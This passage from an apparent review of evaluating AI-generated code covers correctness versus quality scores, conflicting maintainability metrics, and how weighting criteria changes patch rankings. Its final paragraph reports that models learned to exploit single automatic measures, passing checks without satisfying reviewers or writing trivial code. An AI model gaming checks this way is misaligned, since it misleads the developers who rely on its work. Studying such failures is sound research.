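The correlation between correctness and this score was only 0.075, even though correctness makes up a fifth of the score, which should raise the correlation. Ghalandarian and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and plan to repeat the analysis without it.

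However, only 16 of the 340 solutions counted as failures, and the models passed between 96% and 99% of the tests on average. Test scores that vary so little would predict little about quality even if correctness and quality were related in general. The result shows only that a near-perfect test score predicts little about the structure of simple programs.

*PreMaQ* (Wakamatsu, Ishimoto et al., 2026) avoids this problem by comparing only correct solutions. For 57% of 2,695 Python tasks, at least two of the four models produced a correct solution. The best and worst correct solutions to those tasks differed by an average of 2.83 points on a 10-point score for code smells (signs of poor design) and 8.49 points on a 100-point maintainability index.

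The code-smell score and the maintainability index sometimes disagree. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 tasks, they rank the four models' correct solutions in exactly opposite orders. The code-smell score depends on problems flagged by an automatic checker, while the maintainability index depends on length, vocabulary and the number of paths through the code. Both are meant to measure how easy code is to maintain, so anyone choosing between them has to decide which of these properties matter more.

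### Why one score needs weights

Suppose two patches are both correct and someone has scored them out of 10 on each criterion.

| | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security | Equal weights | Speed counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Patch B | 10 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7.6 | 7.2 |

Patch B scores higher when the criteria have equal weights, but A scores higher if speed counts double, though neither patch has changed. A video game studio might reasonably choose A, and volunteers who maintain a library in their spare time might choose B.

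Two patches can be ranked without weighting the criteria when one is at least as good as the other on every criterion. If the four criteria besides correctness were unrelated and there were no ties, this would happen for only one in eight pairs of correct patches. It would happen more often if patches that did well on one criterion tended to do well on the others.

Weighting scores equally is also a choice, and its effect depends on their scales. The spread of Bradley–Terry scores depends partly on training, so adding the scores of five separately trained reward models would give the most weight to the model with the widest spread. Paul and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their experiment merging five single-criterion models into one. The merged model averaged 77.1%, compared with 87.9% for a model trained on all the data together without instructions naming the criteria.

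In practice, the weights come from very different sources. Ghalandarian and colleagues chose equal weights and say that these may not match real priorities. Wakamatsu and colleagues took theirs from earlier research, so one error counts as much as five breaches of convention. When a Themis model scores code on all five criteria at once, the balance between them comes from its training, and no one has chosen it explicitly.

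FrontierCode lets each project's maintainers choose which criteria a patch must meet and how much weight each part of the assessment carries. A patch that fails any required criterion scores zero, so good style can't make up for a bug. Maintainers have a better claim to set the weights than a researcher does, because they know what the code is for and will have to maintain it, but their weights apply only to their own project.

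Kadam refuses to combine correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security into one score, and warns that models learn to exploit a single automatic measure. Some models produced fixes that passed the automatic check but did not satisfy human reviewers, and others learned to write trivial code. Separate scores are more informative for a person choosing between A and B. But a developer who uses a reward model to train a language model usually needs a single number for each response, so either the game studio's patch or the volunteers' will score higher.
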